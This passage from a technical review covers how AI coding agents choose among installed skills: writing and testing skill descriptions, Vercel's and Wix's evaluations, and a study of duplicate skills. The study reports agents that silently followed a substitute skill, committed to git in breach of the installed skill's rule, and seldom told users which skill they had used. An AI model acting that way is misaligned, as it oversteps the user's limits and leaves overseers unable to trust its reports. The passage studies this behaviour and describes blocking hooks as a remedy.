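| SkillRouter | The same, plus reranking of 20 candidates | 0.5 s |
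| Qwen3 retriever and reranker, 8 billion parameters each | Reranking of 20 candidates | 2.9 s |
| GAVEL with Qwen3-32B | The agent's model reads about nine skills | About 0.5 s (estimate) |
| Qwen3-32B choosing from 20 full files | The model reads all 20 in one prompt | 26 to 124 s |

R3's models are the same size as SkillRouter's, but Wang and colleagues did not measure R3's delay. They suggest using the retriever alone when a broad shortlist matters more than the exact order. On their own test, the reranker improved the ranking at the top of the list but lowered recall in the first ten results from 91.8% to 89.9%.

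Chen and colleagues estimate that three GAVEL selections in a session would cost about $0.24 at GPT-5.6 Sol's August 2026 prices. Keeping 100 skill descriptions in the prompt for 50 model calls would cost about $0.25, so the two methods cost nearly the same for a library of that size. Listing every skill costs more as the library grows, while GAVEL's cost stays the same.

It is harder to handle a skill that the agent turns out to need only after the selection. Suppose the user asks for minutes of the board call, and the transcript mentions a spreadsheet of budget figures that has to go in an appendix. A selector that saw only the request had no reason to include `xlsx`. GAVEL and the providers' tool search can select again at that point, but the agent or a classifier first has to detect that a skill or tool is missing. Anthropic suggests listing the available categories of tools in the prompt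 to show the model what it could search for.

Another option is to choose a new shortlist at every step. The method in *ToolChoiceConfusion* (2026) records what each tool needs and produces, and shows the agent only the tools that can move the task forward now. *ToolMenuBench* (2026) notes that a tool can be relevant to a request but premature or unsafe at the current step. For example, a tool that emails meeting minutes to the board is relevant from the start, but the agent should not have it before the minutes exist. This approach depends on accurate records of what every tool needs and does, which a folder of written instructions usually lacks.

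A longer shortlist is the simplest way to avoid leaving out a skill or tool the agent needs, but it brings back some of the competing options that preselection was meant to remove. In SkillRouter's agent tests, giving agents ten skills instead of one raised success from 26.5% to 28.6% on tasks that need several skills and lowered it from 29.9% to 26.0% on tasks that need only one. Both differences could be due to chance, and together they nearly cancel out.

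## Writing and testing the description that triggers a skill

Even after a good selector has shortened the list, the agent still chooses a skill based on the description its author wrote. That description has to separate the requests that call for the skill from all the others a user might type. If it is too narrow, the agent will miss some requests that need the skill, while a description that is too broad will cause it to load the skill unnecessarily.

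### One description, rewritten twice

Suppose the author of the meeting-minutes skill starts with a poor description and rewrites it twice:

```
Version 1: Formats meeting minutes.

Version 2 of the description reads, "Writes minutes of meetings. Use whenever the user mentions a meeting, a call or a transcript, even if they don't ask for minutes."

Version 3: Writes minutes from a transcript or notes. Use when the user
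  wants a written record of what people discussed or decided, even if
  they don't ask for minutes. Not for scheduling, transcribing
  recordings or answering single questions about a meeting.
```

The author then tries seven requests. The results below are invented and show what a literal-minded reader would do with each version. A real agent would be less consistent.

| Request | Should it load? | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
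|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Draft minutes from this transcript." | Yes | Loads | Loads | Loads |
| "Can you write up Tuesday's board call?" | Yes | Misses | Loads | Loads |
| "Put what we agreed on Thursday in writing for Priya." | Yes | Misses | Misses | Loads |
| "What time did the board call start?" | No | Ignores | Loads | Ignores |
| "Move the budget meeting to Friday." | No | Ignores | Loads | Ignores |
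| "Make a transcript of this recording." | No | Ignores | Loads | Ignores |
| "Write a press summary of the board call." | No | Ignores | Loads | Loads |

Version 1 gets five of the seven requests right but misses two of the three the skill exists for. Version 2 fixes one of those but also activates on four requests for other jobs, because it lists words that appear in them too. Version 3 describes the result the user wants, so it covers the request about Thursday, which doesn't mention a meeting. It still activates wrongly on the press summary, which is also a written record of what people discussed. The author could exclude press summaries, but exclusions only cover cases that somebody has thought of.

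### What the official guides recommend

Anthropic's *Skill authoring best practices* says a description should be written in the third person, state what the skill does and when to use it, and include key terms a user is likely to mention. It advises against vague descriptions such as "Helps with documents". Anthropic's *The Complete Guide to Building Skills for Claude*, from January 2026, adds that a precise description can still fail if it uses the developer's vocabulary, such as "Project entity model with hierarchical relationships", instead of words a user would use in a request.

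The format's own guide, Agent Skills' *Optimizing skill descriptions*, recommends phrasing the part about when to use the skill as an instruction ("Use this skill when...") and describing the user's goal instead of how the skill works. It expands "Process CSV files" into a description that lists summary statistics, charts and data cleaning, and covers requests that don't mention "CSV".

Both Anthropic and the format's guide tell authors to err on the side of "pushy" descriptions. Anthropic's *Skill Creator*, a skill for writing other skills, says that Claude tends to "undertrigger", or fail to use skills that would help. It suggests telling Claude to use a dashboard skill whenever the user mentions data visualisation or internal metrics, even if the user doesn't ask for a dashboard.

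When a skill loads too often, Anthropic recommends adding exclusions to its description. For example, a statistics skill's description can tell the agent not to use it for simple data exploration and name the skill to use instead. Exclusions can cause false matches in similarity search, because "not for scheduling" puts the word "scheduling" in the description. *SkillAxe* (2026), a system for improving skills written by models, therefore extracts the phrases that should and should not trigger a skill and checks whether their vectors are far enough apart. A language model that reads the whole sentence should handle the "not" better.

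Some missed activations have little to do with the description's wording. Agent Skills notes that an agent may ignore a PDF skill whose description matches perfectly when the user only says "read this PDF", because it can do that with its basic tools. Rewriting the description to force activation would help the user only if the skill contains a rule that the agent would otherwise break.

### How to test a description

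The procedure in Agent Skills' guide needs a list of requests, a script and the agent's log:

1. Write about 20 realistic requests, 8 to 10 that should trigger the skill and 8 to 10 that should not. Vary the length and formality, and include typos, file names and some requests that don't name the subject.
2. Make the negative requests near misses. For a skill that analyses CSV files, a request to load a CSV file into a database is a useful test, while a question about the weather tests nothing.
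3. Put about 60% of the requests in a training set and hold back the other 40%, with a similar mix in each.
4. Run every request three times with the skill installed and calculate the trigger rate, the share of runs in which the agent loaded it. A positive request passes if the rate is above 0.5, and a negative one passes if it is below.
5. Revise the description using only the failures in the training set, then test again. Five rounds are usually enough.
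6. Keep the version that does best on the held-back requests, which may not be the last one, and try it on 5 to 10 new requests.

The held-back set shows whether an edit has helped in general or only with the phrases the author was looking at. The guide also warns against copying keywords from failed requests into the description, since this may help only with those requests. An author who sees the press-summary failure should instead describe the general difference between minutes and publicity.

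These are small samples. If runs are independent and the agent loads the skill with probability p in each, a positive request passes with probability p²(3 − 2p). A request that triggers the skill in 70% of runs therefore passes 78% of the time, and one that triggers it in 40% of runs passes 35% of the time. With eight held-back requests, each one accounts for 12.5 percentage points of the score, so a one-request lead is weak evidence that one version is better.

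The pass mark is also lenient, because a description can pass on every request that should trigger the skill even if the agent loads it in only two of three runs for each. Anthropic suggests that a skill should trigger on 90% of relevant requests but calls its targets aspirational. An author who needs a rule to apply every time should check the average trigger rate as well as the number of passes.

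Anthropic recommends running each test in a fresh session, because text left over from writing the skill can hide gaps in it. The other installed skills should also match what users have, because a description that passes alone may fail alongside many others.

In January 2026, Anthropic's skill-creator could suggest test cases but not run them. Anthropic has since added automated tests that run in separate clean contexts, and a tool that tries a description on sample requests and suggests edits. *Improving skill-creator* reports that the tool improved triggering on five of Anthropic's six public document skills. It does not give the size of the improvements or the number of sample requests, so it shows little more than that the tool can help.

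### Letting a model rewrite the description

The most informative test of automatic rewriting comes from Microsoft. Zhou, Alqudah and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Rewrite Suffices*, worked on a company chat agent with nine skills, including people search, email and calendar scheduling. A model wrote a description from the skill's name alone. It then revised the description after seeing requests that the agent had wrongly sent to the skill or failed to send to it. The researchers replaced one description at a time, leaving the other eight as people had written them, and scored the agent on 372 test requests:

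| Source of the description | Average F1 |
|---|---|
| Written and tuned by people | 79.4% |
| Written by a model from the skill's name | 78.4% |
| The same, after one rewrite based on errors | 79.2% |
| The same, after up to ten rewrites | 79.2% |

The scores differ by at most one point, partly because the score covers all nine skills and only one description changed. Automatic rewriting mainly saved time. It took 3.8 minutes instead of 120, although that comparison comes from one person tuning one skill.

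Rewriting helped more on ToolBench, where many descriptions are short notes for programmers. When the system first had to find candidates in the full catalogue, F1 rose from about 71% by 4.5 points with one rewrite and by 5.1 points with up to 30 rounds. Tools that started below 65% on the training requests gained 6.3 points on average, and the rest gained 0.6. When the model chose from a fixed list of 3 to 15 tools, F1 was already about 91% and rewriting added less than a point. Descriptions that a model wrote without seeing any errors made selection from these short lists slightly worse. An author should therefore focus on descriptions that are failing and give the model real selection errors to work from.

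Zhou and colleagues also argue that no wording can separate two skills whose jobs overlap. They cite two of the nine skills whose scores rose by about 30 points on the training requests, and say that neither beat the human-written description on the test. Their results show both slightly ahead, by 1.6 and 0.3 points. The argument is logically sound, because when two skills both suit a request, no description can make either one the wrong choice, but these figures do little to support it.

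Rewriting can help more with tools than with skills because a tool's description also affects how the model fills in the arguments. In *Learning to Rewrite Tool Descriptions for Reliable LLM-Agent Tool Use*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write a new description from a tool's existing definition, without running the tool. In one case, it expanded "Get Walk Score" with valid ranges for latitude and longitude and a warning not to use the tool for live traffic data. They compared its descriptions with the originals and with versions that a model had improved by following general guidelines. In these tests, GPT-4.1 used tools that had not appeared in the small model's training.

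| Share of requests completed | Original | General guidelines | Trained rewriter |
|---|---|---|---|
| StableToolBench, one step | 59.2% | 61.6% | 60.7% |
| StableToolBench, several steps | 33.5% | 41.5% | 44.6% |
| Film database | 49.5% | 58.0% | 74.9% |
| Spotify | 34.9% | 45.7% | 49.3% |

General guidelines were enough for single-step requests and brought much of the improvement on most other requests. The trained rewriter's advantage over the original descriptions grew when the researchers added up to 150 other tools. On BFCL, the rewriter raised newer models' scores by at most 2.4 points. All these scores also depend on correct arguments, so they don't show how much of the gain came from choosing better tools. Guo and colleagues warn that the rewriter may add restrictions that the tool doesn't have.

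A rewritten description can read well and still fail to trigger the skill, so it needs testing in the agent that will use it. *SkillReducer* (2026), which shortens descriptions to save tokens, tests them by sending requests to Claude Code and checking whether it invokes the skill. If the short version fails, the system restores some of the text, and if that also fails, it goes back to the original. Given this fallback, it is unsurprising that the system preserved triggering for every non-obsolete skill in a set of 600. About a quarter of the skills had no description or one of at most 40 tokens, and for these the system wrote a new one from the skill's instructions.

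Improving a skill's instructions without changing its description can be wasted effort, because the agent may still not load the skill. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* (2026) tested skills that an automatic method had improved without changing their descriptions. On one benchmark, the agent did not load the original skill or the improved one in any of 75 runs unless the prompt told it to. On another, it loaded the original in 21 of 120 runs and an improved version in 37, although the description was the same. How often an agent loads a skill can evidently vary a lot for reasons other than the description.

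### Vercel's test of a skill against an always-loaded file

An author can also avoid the selection problem by putting the text where the agent always sees it. Many programming agents read AGENTS.md from the project's main folder and keep its contents in context throughout the session. Claude Code's equivalent is CLAUDE.md. More than 60,000 open-source projects use an AGENTS.md file, according to The Decoder's *A simple text file beats complex skill systems for AI coding agents*.

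Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, compared the two approaches in January 2026. It wrote programming tasks that need features new in Next.js 16, which were missing from the models' training data, and checked whether the agent's code built, passed an automatic style check (linting) and passed tests. Vercel's *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* reports these results:

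| What the agent had | Build | Lint | Tests | Overall pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documentation | 84% | 95% | 63% | 53% |
| Documentation skill | 84% | 89% | 58% | 53% |
| Skill, with an instruction in AGENTS.md to use it | 95% | 100% | 84% | 79% |
| Documentation index in AGENTS.md | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

When the skill was only installed, the agent did not invoke it in 56% of cases. Adding an instruction to invoke it raised the invocation rate to more than 95%, but the wording of the instruction affected the agent's work. When told that it must invoke the skill, the agent read the documentation first and paid too little attention to the project. In one task, it wrote the right page but left out a necessary change to the configuration file. It made both changes when told to explore the project before invoking the skill.

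Vercel doesn't report the number of runs or which model it used. The percentages in the table would all fit a set of 19 tasks. If so, the index's 21-point lead over the skill with an instruction amounts to four tasks. Vercel wrote the framework, the skill, the index and the tests, and revised the tests during the project. The company says it had expected skills to win, which makes it less likely that it deliberately favoured the index, but no outside group chose the tasks or checked the results.

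The index and the skill also differ in more than one way. The index is an 8-kilobyte list of where to find each documentation file, and the agent still has to open the right one. It came with an instruction to rely on the documentation over the model's memory. The higher score could come from the index always being visible, from that instruction, or from the index being easier to navigate than the skill. Every task was about Next.js, so the test could not measure the downside of including the same text in unrelated work.

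### Wix's comparison of skills and documentation

The website builder Wix ran a larger comparison with less dramatic results. In *We Ran 250 AI Agent Evals*, agents did programming tasks with the ordinary documentation, an improved version of it, or ready-made skills, with three runs per task in each condition. On tasks that extended a Wix app, agents completed 85% with the improved documentation and 78% with skills. On tasks that used Wix's programming interfaces, where the skills came with an MCP server, agents completed 80% with either.

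The skills performed worse mostly because of small mistakes in them. One included an instruction to build a component with a library that did not match the project, so agents had to start again and used 94% more tokens than agents with the improved documentation. Accurate skills cut token use by 30% to 50%.

Wix's agents had either the documentation or the skills, so the results show how useful the material was once an agent had it. Wix did not measure triggering, so the results neither confirm nor contradict Vercel's 56%. The comparison also favours the documentation, because Wix's technical writers corrected it after studying where agents failed but left the skills as they were. The agents judged whether they had completed each task, which makes a seven-point difference hard to trust.

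### Always-loaded text or text on demand

Loading text on demand usually uses fewer tokens than including it in every session. An 8-kilobyte index is roughly 2,000 tokens, while a skill's entry in the list takes about 100. If the agent needs the text in a share p of sessions, the skill uses an average of about 100 + 2,000p tokens per session, which is below 2,000 as long as p is under 95%. When every run needs the text, a skill adds a slight overhead because the agent takes a step to load it. *Does Your Generalist Skill Optimizer Really Incentivize Agentic Tasks?* measured that overhead at 6% to 7%.

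Text that is always loaded doesn't depend on the agent activating a skill. An office that never wants pay to appear in its minutes could put that rule in CLAUDE.md and leave the procedure for writing minutes in the skill. Anthropic similarly recommends CLAUDE.md for facts and a skill for anything that has grown into a procedure. Vercel recommends the always-loaded file for general knowledge of a framework, and skills for specific jobs that a user starts on purpose, such as upgrading to a new version.

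One intermediate option is a line of always-loaded text that tells the agent when to use a skill, as in Vercel's third condition. Another, in Claude Code, is to add a `paths` field to a skill's header, so that the agent loads the skill automatically only while working with matching files. This prevents some unneeded activations without relying on the model's reading of the description, but it only works when a file's type or location indicates the task.

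### When every author is insistent

A description that urges the agent to use a skill can help that skill but make the agent worse at choosing across the whole library. Suppose ten skills handle documents, and one author adds "use this whenever the user mentions a document". The agent will probably load that skill more often, including for some requests that suit the other nine better. If the other authors add the same sentence, the list of descriptions gets longer and the sentence no longer helps the agent choose, because a request to tidy up a contract now seems to fit all ten skills.

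Each author still has a reason to write a pushy description. Authors notice when the agent ignores their own skill, while unneeded activations cause problems for the user and the other skills. Longer descriptions also take up more of the list's shared space, which can cause other skills' descriptions to be dropped. Authors can cause all this by following the advice to be pushy, even if they aren't trying to compete with other skills.

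This is a prediction from how selection works, and there is little direct evidence for it. It is consistent with the masking experiment in *Lost in Implicit Routing* and with the wrong choices in Skill-Use, which mostly involved broadly described skills. Microsoft's production test can't confirm or rule it out, because Zhou and colleagues changed one description at a time. On ToolBench, they also tried rewriting a tool's description together with that of the tool it was most often confused with, which made almost no difference. That doesn't test the prediction either, because both rewrites used examples of wrong choices, which makes descriptions more distinct instead of making them all broader.

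A team that controls its whole library can reduce the problem by pooling its tests. The requests that should trigger one skill then serve as near misses for all the others, so an author who broadens a description soon sees which other skills lose requests to it. If the same request is listed as a trigger for two skills, the team has to decide which one should handle it, because rewording the descriptions can't settle that question.

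## When two installed skills do the same job

If nobody decides which skill to use, the agent decides during the task, and the user may never find out. Yan and colleagues give an example in *One Skill Too Many*. A project's `checkpoint` skill saves a note so that somebody else can take over the work. Its instructions forbid any change to the state of git, which records versions of the project's files. With only this skill installed, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the note without committing anything (recording a new version in git). The researchers then added a second skill for the same job, called `checkpoint-2`. This time the model used `checkpoint-2`, committed the work and did not mention which skill it had followed. Both runs completed the task, so a benchmark that checks only for completion would pass both.

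The study, published in October 2026, measures how often agents face such a choice and what the user loses when the wrong skill wins.

### Finding the pairs and scoring them

Yan and colleagues looked for pairs of skills that people have, or could easily have, installed together. They took snapshots of 20,947 public repositories and worked out which skills Claude Code would load in each real project. A similarity search over skill names and descriptions produced 822,109 candidate pairs. GPT-6 Astra then classified a random sample of 3,754 pairs and labelled 1,639 as containing two skills that do the same job.

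The researchers tested 312 of these pairs in Claude Code with Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 5. Both skills came from the same project in 84 pairs. For the other 228, they paired a project's skill with one by a different author, as a user might. In each pair, they treated one skill as the one the user wants and called it the "installed skill". They called the other the "similar skill". Every request was for the installed skill's job, without naming the skill or using phrases from its description.

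An agent can complete a task without doing what the skill requires, so they scored each skill's core functions. A core function is a requirement that appears word for word in the skill's file, that can be checked in the output, and that a competent model would usually not meet without the skill. Before any run, GPT-6 Astra read one skill at a time and listed its core functions, finding an average of 8.4 per skill. It ranked them mainly by how strongly the skill words them and how close they are to the skill's purpose. Fidelity is the share of the three highest-ranked applicable core functions that the agent fulfils in a run.

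A core function is shared if the similar skill also requires it, and exclusive if not. Suppose an office has the meeting-minutes skill and adds `board-minutes`, which also puts decisions before actions but has no rule about pay or about actions without an owner. Putting decisions first is a shared core function of meeting-minutes, while leaving out pay and writing "no owner" are exclusive. If the agent follows `board-minutes` and meets only the shared requirement, fidelity is one-third, even if the minutes are otherwise excellent. In the tested pairs, 73% of the installed skill's core functions were exclusive.

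For each pair, the researchers tested the installed skill alone, the similar skill alone, both together, and the installed skill beside an unrelated one. In further runs, they changed the order of the list or moved the similar skill to another location. They made 6,368 runs in total, including repeats and a later experiment with a hook.

They also raised Claude Code's limit on the length of its skill list to 20,000 characters. Under the default limit, 95.8% of the lists for Opus 5 would have lost at least one of the two descriptions. The results therefore apply to agents that can read both descriptions, and many real agents cannot.

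### How common such pairs are

An estimated 23.5% of installed skills, or about 10,100, are in a project that has another skill for the same job (95% interval 21.2% to 25.7%). For example, one project has both `anthropics-skills--docx` and `openai-skills--doc`, which both handle Word documents. For 63.7% of installed skills, the user could add a skill by another author that does the same job.

Many competing pairs appear when somebody copies a whole collection of skills into a project. Yan and colleagues found 489 projects that had done this, with up to 1,382 skills each. In these projects, 37% of the skills they checked had a competitor, compared with 19% elsewhere. People normally reuse a skill by copying it, because skills have no package manager to track versions or dependencies, as *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills* (2026) points out. *SkillCenter* (2026) found 41 identical copies of one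 of Anthropic's presentation skills in 35 repositories.

Identical copies would not give conflicting instructions, and Yan and colleagues left them out of their estimate. They treated two files as versions of one skill if at least 80% of the five-word sequences found in either file appeared in both. This threshold also excludes a troublesome case, in which somebody copies a long skill and changes a single rule. The estimate is probably also low because the researchers checked only the most similar skill in each list, and because public repositories seldom include the personal skills and plugins that developers add on their own machines.

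A framework could not reliably find skills that do the same job by comparing their descriptions. Among pairs of skills from different projects whose descriptions had a cosine similarity below 0.9, only 10% to 37% did the same job, depending on how similar the descriptions were. Some pairs with quite different descriptions did the same job, so a higher similarity cut-off would miss them.

In 56% of the pairs found within projects, the installed skill mainly sets conventions, such as the format of a commit message. In another 35%, it supplies knowledge or tools that a model would otherwise lack, and in about 9% it includes scripts.

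### What the user loses

Adding a similar skill lowered the share of runs that used the installed skill by 19.9 percentage points, compared with 5.9 points for an unrelated skill.

| Skills available | Used the installed skill | Used only the other skill | Used neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed skill alone | 70% | Not applicable | 30% |
| Installed and unrelated skill | 64% | 0.1% | 36% |
| Installed and similar skill | 50% | 12% | 38% |

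Yan and colleagues report that a similar skill reduces use of the installed one by one run in five. The agent used the similar skill instead, which they call substitution, in only about one run in eight. The rest of the fall comes from runs in which the agent opened neither skill, and an unrelated skill increased those almost as much. A similar skill lowered use of the installed skill by 14.0 points more than an unrelated one did.

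Task completion rose by 1.9 points, which could easily be chance, but fidelity fell by 2.6 points. The loss was entirely in the exclusive core functions. The share of these that agents fulfilled fell by 5.6 points, while fulfillment of the shared ones hardly changed (+0.1). An unrelated skill lowered fidelity by only 0.2 points.

These losses look small beside a 20-point fall in use. One reason is that even complete replacement would have lowered fidelity by only 11 points. Agents fulfilled 57.3% of the first three core functions with the installed skill alone and 46.3% with the similar skill alone. They probably perform some of these functions even without a skill. Han and colleagues tested for this in Skill-Use, but Yan and colleagues relied on GPT-6 Astra's judgement of what a model would do and did not run the tasks with both skills removed.

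The average also gives a missing heading the same weight as an unwanted commit, so a fidelity loss of a few points is a poor measure of the risk for someone who installed `checkpoint` to keep an agent from touching git.

Like Song and Wei, Yan and colleagues divided the loss according to which skills the agent used:

| What the agent used | Share of runs | Share of the fidelity loss |
|---|---|---|
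| The installed skill, with or without the similar one | 50% | 20% |
| Only the similar skill | 12% | 36% |
| Neither skill | 38% | 45% |

Substitution was linked to the largest loss of fidelity per run, 8.0 points. The 45% for runs that used neither skill is harder to interpret, because nearly as many runs used neither when the second skill was unrelated, and overall fidelity then barely changed. Sorting runs by what the agent did also doesn't show what caused the loss, since an agent may skip both skills on certain kinds of task. The clearest result is the contrast between similar and unrelated skills, because the researchers controlled that difference.

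### What decides which skill the agent uses

Location made the largest difference. Yan and colleagues tested this with 81 pairs of skills with the same name, keeping the installed skill in the project and moving the similar one. The figures below include runs in which the agent read the installed skill's files without formally invoking it.

| Where the similar skill was | Runs that used the installed skill | Change |
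|---|---|---|
| Not installed | 64.2% | None |
| In a plugin | 58.0% | −6.2 points |
| In the same project, with `-2` added to its name | 47.3% | −16.9 points |
| In the user's personal folder | 29.2% | −35.0 points |

When the similar skill was in the personal folder, Claude Code's precedence rule removed the installed skill from the list in all 243 runs. The agent used the similar skill in 46.5% of these runs. It still used the installed skill in 29.2%, by finding and reading the skill's files in the project folder. Opus 5 did this in 53.1% of its runs. Removing a project skill from the list therefore does not prevent its use, and a model that explores the project can end up with instructions from both skills.

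When the similar skill was in a plugin, it lowered use of the installed skill about as much as an unrelated skill did in the main experiment, and agents used the similar skill in 2.9% of runs. The plugin prefix on its name may make the installed skill's plain name look like the better match, but the experiment did not separate the effect of the prefix from the other effects of being in a plugin.

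The order in which the skills were listed hardly mattered. Claude Code sorts project skills alphabetically, so the researchers reversed the order by adding one character to the front of the similar skill's name. They separated the effect of position from that of the new name. Order changed use of the installed skill by 0.6 points, with an interval from −2.0 to +3.3, while the extra character raised it by 4.4 points. Studies of tools have found a stronger preference for whichever tool is listed first.

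The models also behaved very differently when both skills were in the project. Haiku 4.5 used neither in 56.4% of runs. Opus 5 used neither in 15.5% but opened both in 36.8%, so evaluating Opus often means looking at how it handled two sets of instructions rather than which skill it picked.

### How rarely the agent mentions its choice

In 113 runs, the agent used the similar skill instead of the installed one. Only one of the 113 final replies (0.9%) named the skill the agent had used. The agent never said that another suitable skill was available or asked the user to choose.

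Agents seldom name the skill they used, whether or not it was a substitute. Across all runs with both skills in the project, 7.7% of final replies named the skill used and 3.2% mentioned that more than one skill was suitable. Most of these replies came from Opus 5, which named the skill in 21.0% of its runs. Users usually have to look through an agent's tool calls to find out which skill it followed.

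The framework could supply this information instead. The Agent Skills guide for developers adding support for the format recommends logging a warning when one skill hides another with the same name. This would help when a personal `checkpoint` replaces the project's, but not when `checkpoint` and `checkpoint-2` are both listed, since neither hides the other. Yan and colleagues propose that frameworks also show which copy of a skill ran and where it came from. This would also reveal runs that use no skill, which are more common than substitutions.

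### The first skill the agent opens

Yan and colleagues argue that the first skill an agent reads determines which instructions it will follow. An agent reads a skill when it invokes the skill or opens or runs a file in the skill's folder.

The researchers found 79 cases in which the same model, given the same pair of skills and the same request, opened the installed skill first under one listing order and the similar skill first under the other. The two runs looked alike up to the first read, with a median of six tool calls each. The runs that opened the similar skill first then fulfilled 9.4 points fewer of the installed skill's exclusive core functions (interval: 4.0 to 15.0). They lost 37% of the exclusive core functions that agents fulfilled with the installed skill alone, but only 8% of the shared ones.

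In 97% of the runs that opened the similar skill first, the agent had not yet changed any file at that point, so a framework could still redirect it without undoing any edits.

The importance of the first read differed greatly between models, however. Performance fell by 22.1 points when Haiku 4.5 opened the similar skill first and by 12.1 points when Sonnet 4.6 did, though the Sonnet result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Opus 5's performance did not fall, apparently because it often went on to read the other skill too.

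Comparing these runs directly could also be misleading. The agent chose which skill to open first, and something else about a run could have affected both that choice and the result. The researchers therefore ran an experiment in which they controlled which skill the agent opened first.

### Redirecting the agent with a hook

A hook is a command that Claude Code runs automatically at a set point in a session. A pre-tool hook runs just before a tool call and can block it, in which case Claude Code shows the model the reason, according to Anthropic's documentation. The researchers' hook worked like this:

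1. If the agent tried to open the similar skill before the installed one, the hook blocked the attempt and told the model to use the installed skill. It gave no hint of what that skill required.
2. Once the agent was using the installed skill, the hook kept blocking the similar one.

They tested the hook on the 187 combinations of pair and model, about a fifth of the total, in which the agent had opened the similar skill first in the main experiment. They ran each combination with and without the hook, in random order, and repeated this for 148 of them, for a total of 670 runs.

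When the hook blocked a first attempt to open the similar skill, the agent switched to the installed one in 96% of cases. Across all runs, the hook raised the share of fulfilled exclusive core functions by 9.1 percentage points (interval 6.0 to 12.1). The gain was 17.8 points in cases where the agent tried to open the similar skill first both with and without the hook. Task completion did not change significantly.

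The overall gain is smaller because the hook often had nothing to block. Without it, agents opened the similar skill first in only 57.3% of runs, even though the researchers had picked these combinations because the agent had done so before. Someone who tries a request once and sees the right skill load therefore learns little about the next run.

On average, redirected runs did as well as runs without the hook in which the agent opened the installed skill first. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, but the interval runs from −10.2 to +10.3, so redirecting the agent may not recover all of the lost performance.

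The experiment is strong evidence that this hook works, but weaker evidence that the first read alone determines the result, because the hook also specified which skill to use and kept the other one closed afterwards. The results for Opus 5 suggest that these other effects mattered. Opening the similar skill first had not lowered Opus's score in the earlier comparison, yet the hook raised its score by 12.8 points in runs where it tried to open that skill first. Keeping Opus from reading both skills may have helped it more than changing which one it read first.

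### When nobody has said which skill should win

The hook also depends on being told which skill should win. The researchers specified this in advance, but a framework usually lacks this information. In a real project, a newly added skill might be a mistake or a deliberate improvement on the old one, and a hook set up for the wrong skill would block the right one just as effectively. Yan and colleagues suggest letting a project declare which skill must win, or asking once about each pair and storing the answer, much as a lockfile records the exact versions of a project's software packages.

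Someone who already knows which skill they want may not need a hook. They can delete the other skill or disable the plugin that provides it. Anthropic also documents permission rules that stop Claude from invoking a particular skill. Hiding a skill from the list is less reliable than deleting it, because the models in this study often read the files of skills that were missing from their list.

Anthropic recommends using a hook to enforce a rule that must always hold. In the `checkpoint` project, a hook that blocks `git commit` would have worked whichever skill the agent chose, provided the hook was in the project's settings. Claude Code also allows a skill to define hooks in its own header, but those apply only after the agent has invoked that skill, so they would be missing when the agent chose another skill instead. The hook in the project's settings would also block commits that the user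 wants, unless somebody limits when it applies, and this kind of hook can't easily check a rule such as "put decisions first".

### The check on Codex and the study's limits

The full study used only Claude Code and cost about $5,550 at API prices. Yan and colleagues repeated the main comparison in Codex with GPT-5.5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 on 193 pairs:

| Effect of adding the similar skill | Codex | Claude Code, same pairs |
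|---|---|---|
| Runs that used the installed skill | −18.2 points | −20.1 points |
| Fidelity on its first three exclusive core functions | −3.4 points | −4.6 points |

Task completion did not fall in Codex either. Because models and frameworks from two companies gave much the same result, the effect is unlikely to be specific to Claude Code. The Codex check did not cover install location or the hook. The location results in particular probably don't apply to Codex, because it can list both skills when they share a name.

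The researchers created nearly three-quarters of the tested pairs themselves. This matters less than it might, because use of the installed skill also fell by 18.3 points among pairs that came from a single project. The selection of skills may matter more, because the researchers could test only skills that run without outside services, and just 48% of the installed skills in confirmed pairs did. Skills that deploy a website or send messages would usually not qualify, although choosing the wrong one could do more harm than a badly formatted commit message.

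The study also relies heavily on one model, GPT-6 Astra. It judged which skills do the same job, extracted the core functions, drafted the requests and scored 594 of the 921 core functions used to measure fidelity. Scripts scored the other 327. Two researchers labelled samples from each step without seeing the model's answers. Their agreement with the model ranged from 0.71 to 0.84, where 1 is perfect, and most values were below the 0.8 that researchers usually want for firm conclusions. Errors in the model's scoring do not seem to have created the effect, since fidelity fell by 4.2 points on core functions that scripts checked and only 1.2 on those that the model judged. But if GPT-6 Astra made a mistake about a skill when extracting its core functions, it may have repeated that mistake when scoring them.

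Finally, fidelity measures only what the installed skill requires. A run that follows the similar skill perfectly counts as a loss, even if the user would have preferred the result. *One Skill Takes Over* (Razmara, Azizi and Aryashad, 2026) makes this point and adds that most of the loss comes from runs in which the agent never opened the installed skill. The study therefore does not show whether a model with both files in its context can follow the compatible rules of each.

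## When two loaded skills give conflicting instructions

An agent sometimes opens both skills, as Opus 5 did in more than a third of the runs described above. It then has to work out how to follow two sets of instructions together. To test whether models can do this, Razmara and colleagues built SkillClash, a benchmark of 16 pairs of skills. Each pair covers one kind of text, such as a commit message, a bug report or a database query. Each skill has six rules and a worked example, and a program checks whether the model's text follows each rule.

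### Four kinds of rule

One pair contains two skills for writing commit messages, the short notes that programmers attach to a change in the code:

| `conventional-commits` | `ticket-first-commits` | How the two rules relate |
|---|---|---|
| First line starts with a type, such as "feat:" or "fix:" | First line starts with the ticket number | Contradictory |
| Includes a "Tested:" line | Includes a "Tested:" line | Shared |
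| Last line is "Signed-off-by:" and a name | Ends with a "Refs:" line | Entangled |
| Includes a "Why:" line | Body is a list of two or more bullets | Exclusive |
| Includes a "Risk:" line | Includes a "Component:" line | Exclusive |
| Includes a "BREAKING CHANGE:" line | Includes a "Rollback:" line | Exclusive |

A message can't follow both contradictory rules, because its first line can't start in two ways. It can follow both entangled rules, but only if the writer arranges the text carefully. Here, the "Refs:" line has to go in the closing block, just above the signature. An exclusive rule appears in only one of the skills, so nothing prevents the model from following it.

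A message can follow all but one of the twelve rules. The two shared rules require the same line, which SkillClash counts once, so a perfect message follows ten distinct rules. The researchers name one skill in each pair as the primary, whose version of the contradictory rule the model should follow, and then repeat the test with the other skill as the primary. A model that follows only the primary skill scores 60%.

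### How often one skill takes over

The researchers put both files in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request, and told the model to follow every applicable rule in every loaded skill. They tested seven models, from small open ones such as Qwen3-4B to Qwen3-235B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

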